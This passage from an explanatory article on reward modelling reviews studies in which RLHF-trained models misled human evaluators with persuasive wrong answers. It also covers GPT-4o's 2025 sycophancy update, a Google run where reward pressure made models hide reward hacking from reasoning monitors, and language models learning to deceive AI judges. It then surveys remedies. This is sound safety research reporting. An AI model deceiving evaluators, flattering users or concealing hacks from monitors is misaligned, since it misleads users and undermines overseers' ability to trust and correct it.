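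In programming, by contrast, the trained model's code became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators therefore relied on running tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test. This is evidence that optimization can exploit a weak check, but not that polish displaces correctness, since the reward did not depend on how readable the code was.

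### Rewarding correctness in the same setup

Wen and colleagues also trained models with the answer key as the reward. They rewarded the reading model only for the right answer and the programming model only for passing all the tests. People then judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions in each task.

Correctness improved in both tasks. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and people accepted far fewer additional wrong outputs than after training on the imperfect rewards. The arguments in the reading task were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often answered "unsure". This is unsurprising because the reward did not depend on the argument. A correct answer can therefore get less approval than it deserves when training ignores the explanation.

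This run shows that reinforcement learning does not always make models more misleading. It does not show whether the imperfect rewards in the main experiment resembled those developers normally use.

### The missing passages

A second team, which had set out to build on this work, inspected and re-ran the code for the reading experiment. They found that neither reward model saw the passage, which held most of the evidence, when scoring an argument. This is consistent with the paper, which lists the task-specific reward model's training inputs as the question, the options, the answer and the argument.

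The language model didn't see much of the passage either, because the code cut each one off after 482 tokens. When the second team had GPT-4o check the shortened texts, it judged 86% to 88% of them insufficient to settle the question. A model given so little text can rarely work out the answer, but it can still learn to argue well. In the second team's reruns, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

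The team then repeated the training with the general reward model, but used the newer Llama 3.1, gave both models the full passage, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 50% to more than 70%, and the reward rose with it.

In another run, the team kept the new model and prompts but removed the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the passages produced most of the improvement. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had in the team's rerun of the original code. The missing passages therefore can't fully explain that fall, and the choice of model or the prompts must have contributed.

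Programming had a milder version of the same problem. The code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to follow. The second team did not retrain the programming model or repeat the task-specific reading setup.

The original team replied that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software, and that companies without the largest computing budgets may face it too. They said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, and that they had never prompted the language model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception.

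The second point has some merit, because annotators often do judge answers without checking the source. But the human verdicts used for the task-specific reward model came from an earlier study of debate, where judges who couldn't read the story had other help, including a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The reward model had no such tool, so the language model wasn't penalized for inventing quotations. The annotators' lack of time also doesn't explain why the language model itself should see only a tenth of the text.

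### What survives

The second team did not repeat the human evaluation, and nothing it found casts doubt on those judgments. People who could see the whole passage did approve more wrong answers after training. The team's findings do weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect, at least at the reported size, when both models can see the evidence.

The reading experiment still shows, more narrowly, what happens when the reward model can score how an argument reads but has almost no information about whether it is true. The language model learned to write more consistent and persuasive arguments without getting more answers right, and its arguments misled both people and the reward model. This situation is unrealistic for questions about a supplied document, because developers can give the reward model the document. It is more realistic for obscure factual questions when the reward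 model has not learned the answer, the annotators don't know it, and nobody looks it up.

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have directly replicated the human evaluation with full passages. The second team measured only accuracy and reward in its improved run, so it is unknown whether the remaining wrong answers, under 30% of the total, had also become more convincing.

The closest later result comes from *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compared language models before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, which the study reports as a 48% increase. Misleading language also became more common. On questions testing political neutrality, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%, with smaller increases in unverified claims and paltering (misleading with selected true statements). These results support the general concern,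 but the study measured how often misleading language appeared, not whether people mistook wrong answers for right ones.

Scores can also rise without better results when developers optimize prompts instead of a model's weights. *Optimizing the Score* cites work by Wahi (2026), in which one change to a prompt raised a score for the model's stated rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The gain came from imitated vocabulary, and the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

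### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company combines many reward signals in reinforcement learning, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

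Several small changes can together reverse which answer training favors, even if none of them would do so alone. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points to the flattering answer's score. Any one change leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.6, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, and training starts to favor it.

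The company's checks before launch missed the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because the other results were good. The trial was a particularly weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the update had added to training, so a fault that users enjoy would raise both the training reward and the trial results.

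Unlike annotators who rank answers, users who give thumbs ratings judge a single answer to their own question, with no instructions about what to value. They may also have a personal stake, for instance when they ask about their own plans or quarrels. Sharma and colleagues found that paid annotators also tend to favor answers that match the user's beliefs.

The case is good evidence that a reward based on approval can change a widely used product for the worse while the usual measurements look fine. It is weaker evidence about coherence and correctness. OpenAI published no accuracy figures. It also published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so the contribution of that signal remains uncertain. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for separating such influences by measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common.

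### Training pressure on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. Developers read this reasoning for signs of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without properly doing the task. Google analyzed a training run in which the model's written reasoning could also affect its reward.

According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%.

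If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, about fourfold, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because the 26% refers to suspicious features, not confirmed hacks, but it suggests that the much larger fall in hacking vocabulary came mostly from a change in wording.

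Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reward process had no access to the reasoning, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. But this evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model.

No annotator ranked anything in Google's run, and the training pressure fell on the reasoning, whereas a preference label usually concerns the final response. The run resembles the reading experiment in what the reward could detect. In the reading experiment, the language model could get a higher reward by making wrong answers read better. In Google's run, it apparently got a higher reward by leaving out the words that revealed a hack, which also made the reasoning less useful to anyone checking for hacks.

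## Ways to make the reward depend on correctness

A reward model may score coherent wrong answers higher because its labels are wrong, or because the labels are right but a shortcut also predicts them. It may also rank some responses correctly by relying on features that fail on others. Each fault needs a different remedy. When a task has a reliable check, developers can use that instead of learned judgements, but the check may cover only part of what they want.

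### Correcting wrong labels

In the worked example with 1,000 pairs, correcting the labels on 100 conflict pairs was enough to put correctness ahead of coherence. In practice, developers first have to find such pairs and look up the answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* attempted something similar with 40 million preference pairs gathered from public datasets, and kept 26 million of them.

In the first stage, people verified labels under strict rules. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run for programming tasks. They could consult language models but made the final decision themselves. The team then tested its reward model on the verified pairs and searched the unverified ones for cases similar to its mistakes. If the reward model gave a verified label probability p, the number of similar pairs retrieved was

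k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up.

The search retrieved eight similar pairs for each wrong prediction, but only one for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence. Language models labeled the retrieved pairs, using human-verified pairs as examples. The search compared conversations and the qualities an answer needed, so it found similar tasks but not necessarily similar conflicts between correctness and coherence.

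An experiment on the first round measured how much the checking mattered by giving the same annotators different amounts of help on three comparable sets of pairs.

| Training data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 |
| Plus pairs that annotators judged by reading | 71.4 |
| Plus pairs judged with written criteria for each pair | 72.1 |
| Plus pairs judged with criteria, search and other tools | 74.2 |

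Reward models trained on the three sets before this work differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from reading alone may be chance. The 3.2-point gain from the full procedure is much harder to explain by chance. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of looking up facts, because the tools included advanced language models as well as search, and the benchmarks measure preference as well as correctness.

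Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, and filtering by language models alone added only 0.1 points. Training on the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama version's score on RM-Bench's Hard pairs from 86.5% to 93.5%. If the discarded labels had been random, reversing them would not have helped, so many of them were probably wrong.

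The second stage involved no people, and one of its filters kept any pair whose label agreed with the existing reward model. A pair therefore stayed in the data if the label and the reward model both ranked a fluent but false response higher.

An approach that takes less work is to allow for wrong labels in the training loss. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The loss includes an estimate of the chance that each pair's label is the reverse of the annotator's real preference.

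This needs no new labels, but labels alone can't always separate mistakes from preferences. In the worked example, annotators chose the correct response in 44% of conflict pairs. That fits either a real 44% preference with no mistakes or a 95% preference for the correct response with 57% of the labels flipped. Someone still has to look up some answers to find out which explanation is closer to the truth.

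### Editing pairs so that only the facts differ

To weaken a shortcut, developers need pairs in which coherence doesn't predict the label. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) created such pairs with a method called Crome. They prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify which qualities matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance, and then to rewrite an answer to make one quality better or worse while changing as little else as possible. For example, Gemini might turn a correct answer about Rome's latitude into a wrong one in nearly the same words, and the label would favor the original.

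To discourage shortcuts, the researchers also place two answers under an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Under a question about eczema, a polished answer about Rome is as useless as a clumsy one. If d is the difference between their scores, the loss is

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d),

which is lowest when d is zero. Developers don't have to list the shortcuts in advance, because any feature that separates the two answers should stop affecting the score.

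With these additions to the UltraFeedback training data, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model using the Bradley-Terry formula reached 85.5% accuracy on RewardBench, up from 79.1% with ordinary training. An earlier method of adding training pairs reached 83.5%. Most of Crome's advantage over that method came from safety questions. On Chat-Hard, the category with the subtlest comparisons, Crome scored 65.8%, below the earlier method's 69.2% but above the 58.9% from ordinary training.

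Crome also picked correct solutions to school word problems more often in best-of-N. Those results were scored against an answer key, so they are better evidence about correctness than the team's other best-of-N test, where GPT-4 chose the winner.

The researchers also tried editing style directly. One version paraphrased an answer and labeled the two wordings a tie. Another rewrote the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content but kept the rejected answer's style. The second version did best on reWordBench, which tests whether rankings hold after changes such as paraphrasing or irrelevant additions. Ties with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, and every version with ties beat factual edits alone. Ties also avoid the overcorrection that Bharadwaj and colleagues saw when the added feature always appeared in the rejected response.

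Crome relies on the language model that writes the edits. If that model's correction is wrong, the new pair trains the reward model on a false preference. The unrelated questions may also teach less than intended, because a reward model could learn to score all off-topic answers equally and still favor polish when both answers are on topic.

### Giving less weight to suspicious pairs

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original pairs and labels but changes how much each pair counts. Before training, it uses simple rules to create plainer versions of each chosen response by removing headings, lists, filler or confident phrases. For mathematics and code, the edited text must keep every number.

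During training, the current reward model scores both the original and the plainer versions. Let s be the average change in the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, plus a penalty if a plainer version loses. The pair's weight is

weight = max(0.1, 1 − s).

If removing the headings cuts a lead from 2.0 to 1.4, a change of 0.6, the weight is 0.4. A change of 0.9 or more gives the minimum weight of 0.1.

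On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where style favors the wrong response, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on Easy pairs barely changed. By the researchers' measure, the method uses about 12% more compute than ordinary training. The gain is worthwhile, but the smaller model still does no better than guessing on Hard pairs.

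The timing of the weight calculation matters because a shortcut develops during training. Calculating the weights only once, before training, reduced Hard accuracy to 38.5%, below that of the ordinary model. Recalculating them more often gave steadily better results.

DynaCF can only test for features that a rule can remove. A rule can easily strip headings, but no simple rule can make an argument less coherent without changing its facts. The method also examines only chosen responses. It lowers the weight of misleading pairs but doesn't supply the conflict pairs that would teach the model what to reward instead.

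### Removing a bias from a finished model

Developers who use someone else's reward model may be unable to retrain it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, change the internal representation from which a finished model computes its score. To find the direction for length, they average the representations of long correct solutions, do the same for concise ones, and subtract. If p is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, and h represents a new response, the corrected representation is

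h − (p · h)p.

The score then no longer depends on how far the response lies along p.

They tested five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. An older model favored long solutions, but several newer ones sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a long correct one, apparently because careful data curation had overcorrected. All five also penalized expressions of doubt, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. Removing the relevant directions reduced both biases, and for some models it also reduced a preference for answers in particular positions.

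The side effects were small on average. With all the corrections combined, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, although the team's statistical test ruled out only losses larger than 5 points. For one Skywork model, the correlation between its preferred confidence statement and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 after correction. But removing too much can do harm. For another model, full removal cut this correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, and only a weaker correction avoided the loss.

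Removing a bias doesn't necessarily make a reward model much better at finding correct answers. When the models chose among 64 solutions to each school word problem, the length correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007, but the share of correct choices rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length evidently caused few of the wrong choices in this test.

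On questions that a reward model could otherwise answer, it favored a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. The correction could not reduce this bias without drawbacks, such as less agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues also classify a preference for the style of particular language models as resistant to the correction.

Coherence might be resistant for the same reason. If a reward model's directions for coherence and correctness had a cosine of 0.8, removing the coherence direction would leave only 60% of the correctness signal, since √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. The researchers did not test a coherence direction, so the real overlap is unknown.

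### Judges that reason before scoring

A standard reward model computes its score in a single pass, so better training data can't give it time to work through a problem. A generative reward model writes an analysis before giving a verdict. The one in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares two responses and can write more reasoning for harder comparisons. *RM-R1* (2025) describes models that write their own rubrics, and reports that reinforcement learning, sorting tasks by type and learning from good examples of reasoning were all essential.

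Reasoning helps most when the judge can work out the answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* includes results on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, for an ordinary reward model and for OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Subject | o3-mini, low effort | o3-mini, high effort | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 63.0 | 67.5 | 76.6 |
| Reasoning | 69.4 | 89.8 | 75.5 |
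| Mathematics | 83.4 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| Coding | 83.3 | 100 | 78.6 |

More effort raised o3-mini's score by about 20 points on reasoning but only 4.5 on knowledge. Thinking longer lets a judge recheck a calculation, but not recall a date it never learned.

The kind of reasoning matters too. Zhang and colleagues' judge did better on correctness when it solved the problem first than when it listed many criteria. They also trained a judge on both approaches, and it learned to use criteria for matters of preference and solutions for matters of fact. That judge scored 78.7% on correctness, compared with 76.4% for a judge trained on unstructured analyses, and also did best on preference, at 72.6%.

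Reasoning may make reward models somewhat less stable. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences that includes paraphrased prompts, found that ordinary scoring models balanced accuracy and consistency better than generative ones.

A more serious problem appears when developers use these judges for training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used judgments from the open model gpt-oss-120b as a stand-in for true quality. gpt-oss-120b labeled data to train smaller judges, which then provided the reward for training other language models. On a fixed set of responses, fine-tuned judges with and without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a fairly similar degree.

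In reinforcement learning with non-reasoning judges, the reward kept rising while the scores from gpt-oss eventually fell. With reasoning judges, both rose. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the language models had learned to deceive AI judges instead of giving better answers. The deception also worked on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where a small Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons.

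A judge that reasons therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, to earn a high reward through deception. It also takes a lot of compute, because it must write an analysis of every response. In this experiment, hosting the reasoning judge took as many GPUs as training the language model.

### Rewarding the judge's reasons

A written analysis lets developers check whether a judge chose well for good reasons. When there are only two options, a judge can often choose correctly by luck or from a superficial cue. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that judges often picked the right response but gave a flawed critique. Right answers with invalid reasoning were rare on competition mathematics, where many wrong answers are possible and a guess is less likely to be right.

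*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. Both o3 and o3-mini chose the set that experts preferred. According to its analysis, o3 found that the other set broke the limit. The analysis from o3-mini cited the winning set's under-100-characters label and praised its emojis.

To measure this difference, the researchers split the written justifications in HelpSteer3 into separate reasons. A language model then matched each of a judge's reasons to at most one human reason. The best judges recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

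The researchers also used the matches as a training reward:

reward = verdict × reasons.

The verdict term is 1 if the judge picks the right response and 0 otherwise. The reasons term is higher when the reasons that match an expert's come early in the judge's list. If the expert gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the term is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the judge's first two match, it is (1/1 + 2/2) / 4 = 0.5.

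Judges trained only on verdicts gave worse reasons after training. The share of their reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. When the reward also depended on the reasons, that share fell to 0.05% and accuracy improved.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
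| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Both terms are necessary. When the researchers rewarded reasons alone, the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted its own analysis.

A language model trained with the improved judge scored 69.1% on creative writing in Arena-Hard-V2, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. This is weaker evidence than the table, because an AI judge scores the benchmark, and Liu and colleagues showed that language models can learn to mislead such judges.

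The method needs human justifications, which are expensive and, as Wu's experiment with swapped responses suggests, may be unreliable. It also gives a judge no reward for finding a factual error that the annotator missed, because the error won't appear among the human reasons.

*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for human justifications. Its judge lists the differences between two responses, quotes the relevant passages and marks each difference as material or immaterial. For instance, factual accuracy is material, but length is not unless the user asked for it. The judge then turns the material differences into a rubric and applies it.

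A much larger language model wrote the training examples. To stop it from inventing criteria to justify a choice, the researchers hid the full responses while it wrote the rubric. They kept an example only if its verdict matched the existing label and its quotations were genuine. An example could still pass both checks if the label was wrong or if the quoted difference didn't make one response better.

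Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge scored 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench. Their claim that it beats all open reward models is based on a comparison that omits stronger ones. Zhang and colleagues' mixed judge, also with 8 billion parameters, scored 91.8% and 82.7%. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 96.4% and 92.8% without writing any reasons, so better data may improve scores on these tests more than a structured analysis does.

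### What verifiable rewards leave out

When a task has a known answer, checking the result avoids many of these problems because a polished response with a wrong result earns no reward. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training on the answer key improved correctness where the imperfect rewards had not. But a check covers only what it tests, so a program can pass two easy tests and fail on harder inputs, and a response can give the right number after a useless explanation.

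Rewards for the final answer leave the reasoning unscored. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such a reward to train a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on puzzles, then tested it on five new kinds of logic problems and games. Answer accuracy rose from 36.0% to 44.2%, and the share of responses with both a correct answer and correct reasoning rose from 15.3% to 18.8%.

By these figures, training made correct answers more common, but the share of them with sound reasoning stayed at about 42%. That percentage is uncertain because a small language model judged the reasoning. It is also far lower than the results for competition mathematics would suggest, perhaps because luck and shortcuts work better on puzzles or because the model was small.

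Step-level labels address part of this problem, because a process reward model trained on them can penalize a false step even when the final answer is right. But the labels are costly to collect, and the reward model can still learn shortcuts.

Developers can also score explanations only when the answer passes the check. For example, they could use

reward = correct × (1 + 0.5 × clarity),

where correct is 0 or 1 and clarity runs from 0 to 1. A wrong answer gets 0 however clear it is, a barely readable correct answer gets 1, and a clear correct answer gets 1.5. This puts correctness first and uses coherence to break ties, like the first hypothetical annotator in the Rome example. It still needs a judge of clarity, which a language model may learn to exploit, but only among responses with correct answers.

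Many open-ended tasks have no answer key. A script can't decide whether a historical summary omits something important or whether advice suits the person asking. Developers can verify some of the claims in such responses, but for the rest they have to rely on human judgements, rubrics or AI judges, which have the faults described above.

### Rewards that were meant to make reasoning matter

Some researchers have tried to reward reasoning for its effect on the answer. If a language model uses its written reasoning, damaging that reasoning should change its answer. A training reward can therefore favor responses whose answers change when the reasoning is damaged.

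Yu and colleagues tested several of these rewards, each combined with the reward for correct answers, and found that the earlier ones backfired. Two were based on how the answer changed when part of the reasoning was cut off. Models trained with these wrote an average of 350 and 316 tokens of reasoning, compared with 1,890 under the answer reward alone. The share of steps with useful information fell from 52% to 41% and 31%. The researchers suggest that the models learned to leave out information and guess, since a guess changes easily whichever part of the reasoning is missing.

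Another method inserted mistakes and rewarded responses whose answers changed as a result. But a model that corrects a mistake keeps its original answer, so the reward discouraged correction. The share of responses with words suggesting self-correction, such as "wait" or "actually", fell from 18% to 12%. In an arithmetic game, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%.

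Yu and colleagues' own method, CRoS, changes the order of the steps but not their content. For each correct response, it calculates

log-probability of the answer after the original reasoning − average log-probability after scrambled reasoning.

Among correct responses to the same question, those with a larger difference get a higher reward. Leaving out information no longer helps, because both versions contain the same steps.

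The model trained with CRoS solved 46.8% of the new problems, compared with 41.8% for the model trained with the answer reward alone. When a planted hint changed its answer, it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 34.0% of the time, up from 18.8%. But the share of correct answers with sound reasoning was still about 42%, judging from the published averages. The reward measures whether the answer depends on the order of the steps, which it can do even when the steps are false.

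The model also became more sycophantic, scoring 0.218, compared with 0.139 for the answer reward alone and 0.106 before training. It refused only 4.0% of unsolvable test problems, compared with 7.6% for the answer reward alone and 11.3% before training. The researchers suggest that a model that depends more on its reasoning may reach an answer in that reasoning even when it should decline, and then repeat it in the final response.

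### Matching the remedy to the fault

Developers can use the tests from earlier sections to narrow down the cause before choosing a remedy.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators often choose the wrong response in pairs with known answers | They can't check the facts or don't have time | Provide search, time and relevant expertise, and verify conflict pairs first |
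| Labels are right, but the reward model fails on conflict pairs | Coherence predicts most of the labels | Add pairs that differ in one fact, and ties that differ only in style |
| Scores change when someone removes headings or filler | The model is learning a shortcut from its training pairs | Reduce the weight of those pairs during training |
| A finished model favors a certain length or penalizes doubt | A simple bias in its internal representation | Remove that direction and test how much to remove |
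| The reward model sides with users who are wrong | Agreement overlaps with useful signals | Retrain with pairs in which the user is wrong, since removing a direction has not worked well |
| A judge misses errors in calculations or code | It assesses the response without solving the problem | Have it solve the problem first, or run a check |
| A judge misses errors of fact | It lacks the information | Give it the source document or search results |
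| A judge chooses correctly but gives vague reasons | Its training rewarded only the verdict | Reward the verdict and the reasons together |
| Final answers are right but explanations are poor | The check covers only the answer | Label the steps, or score explanations only when the answer is correct |
| Reward rises during training but accuracy does not | The language model is exploiting the reward | Stop training, read the highest-scoring responses and correct the reward |
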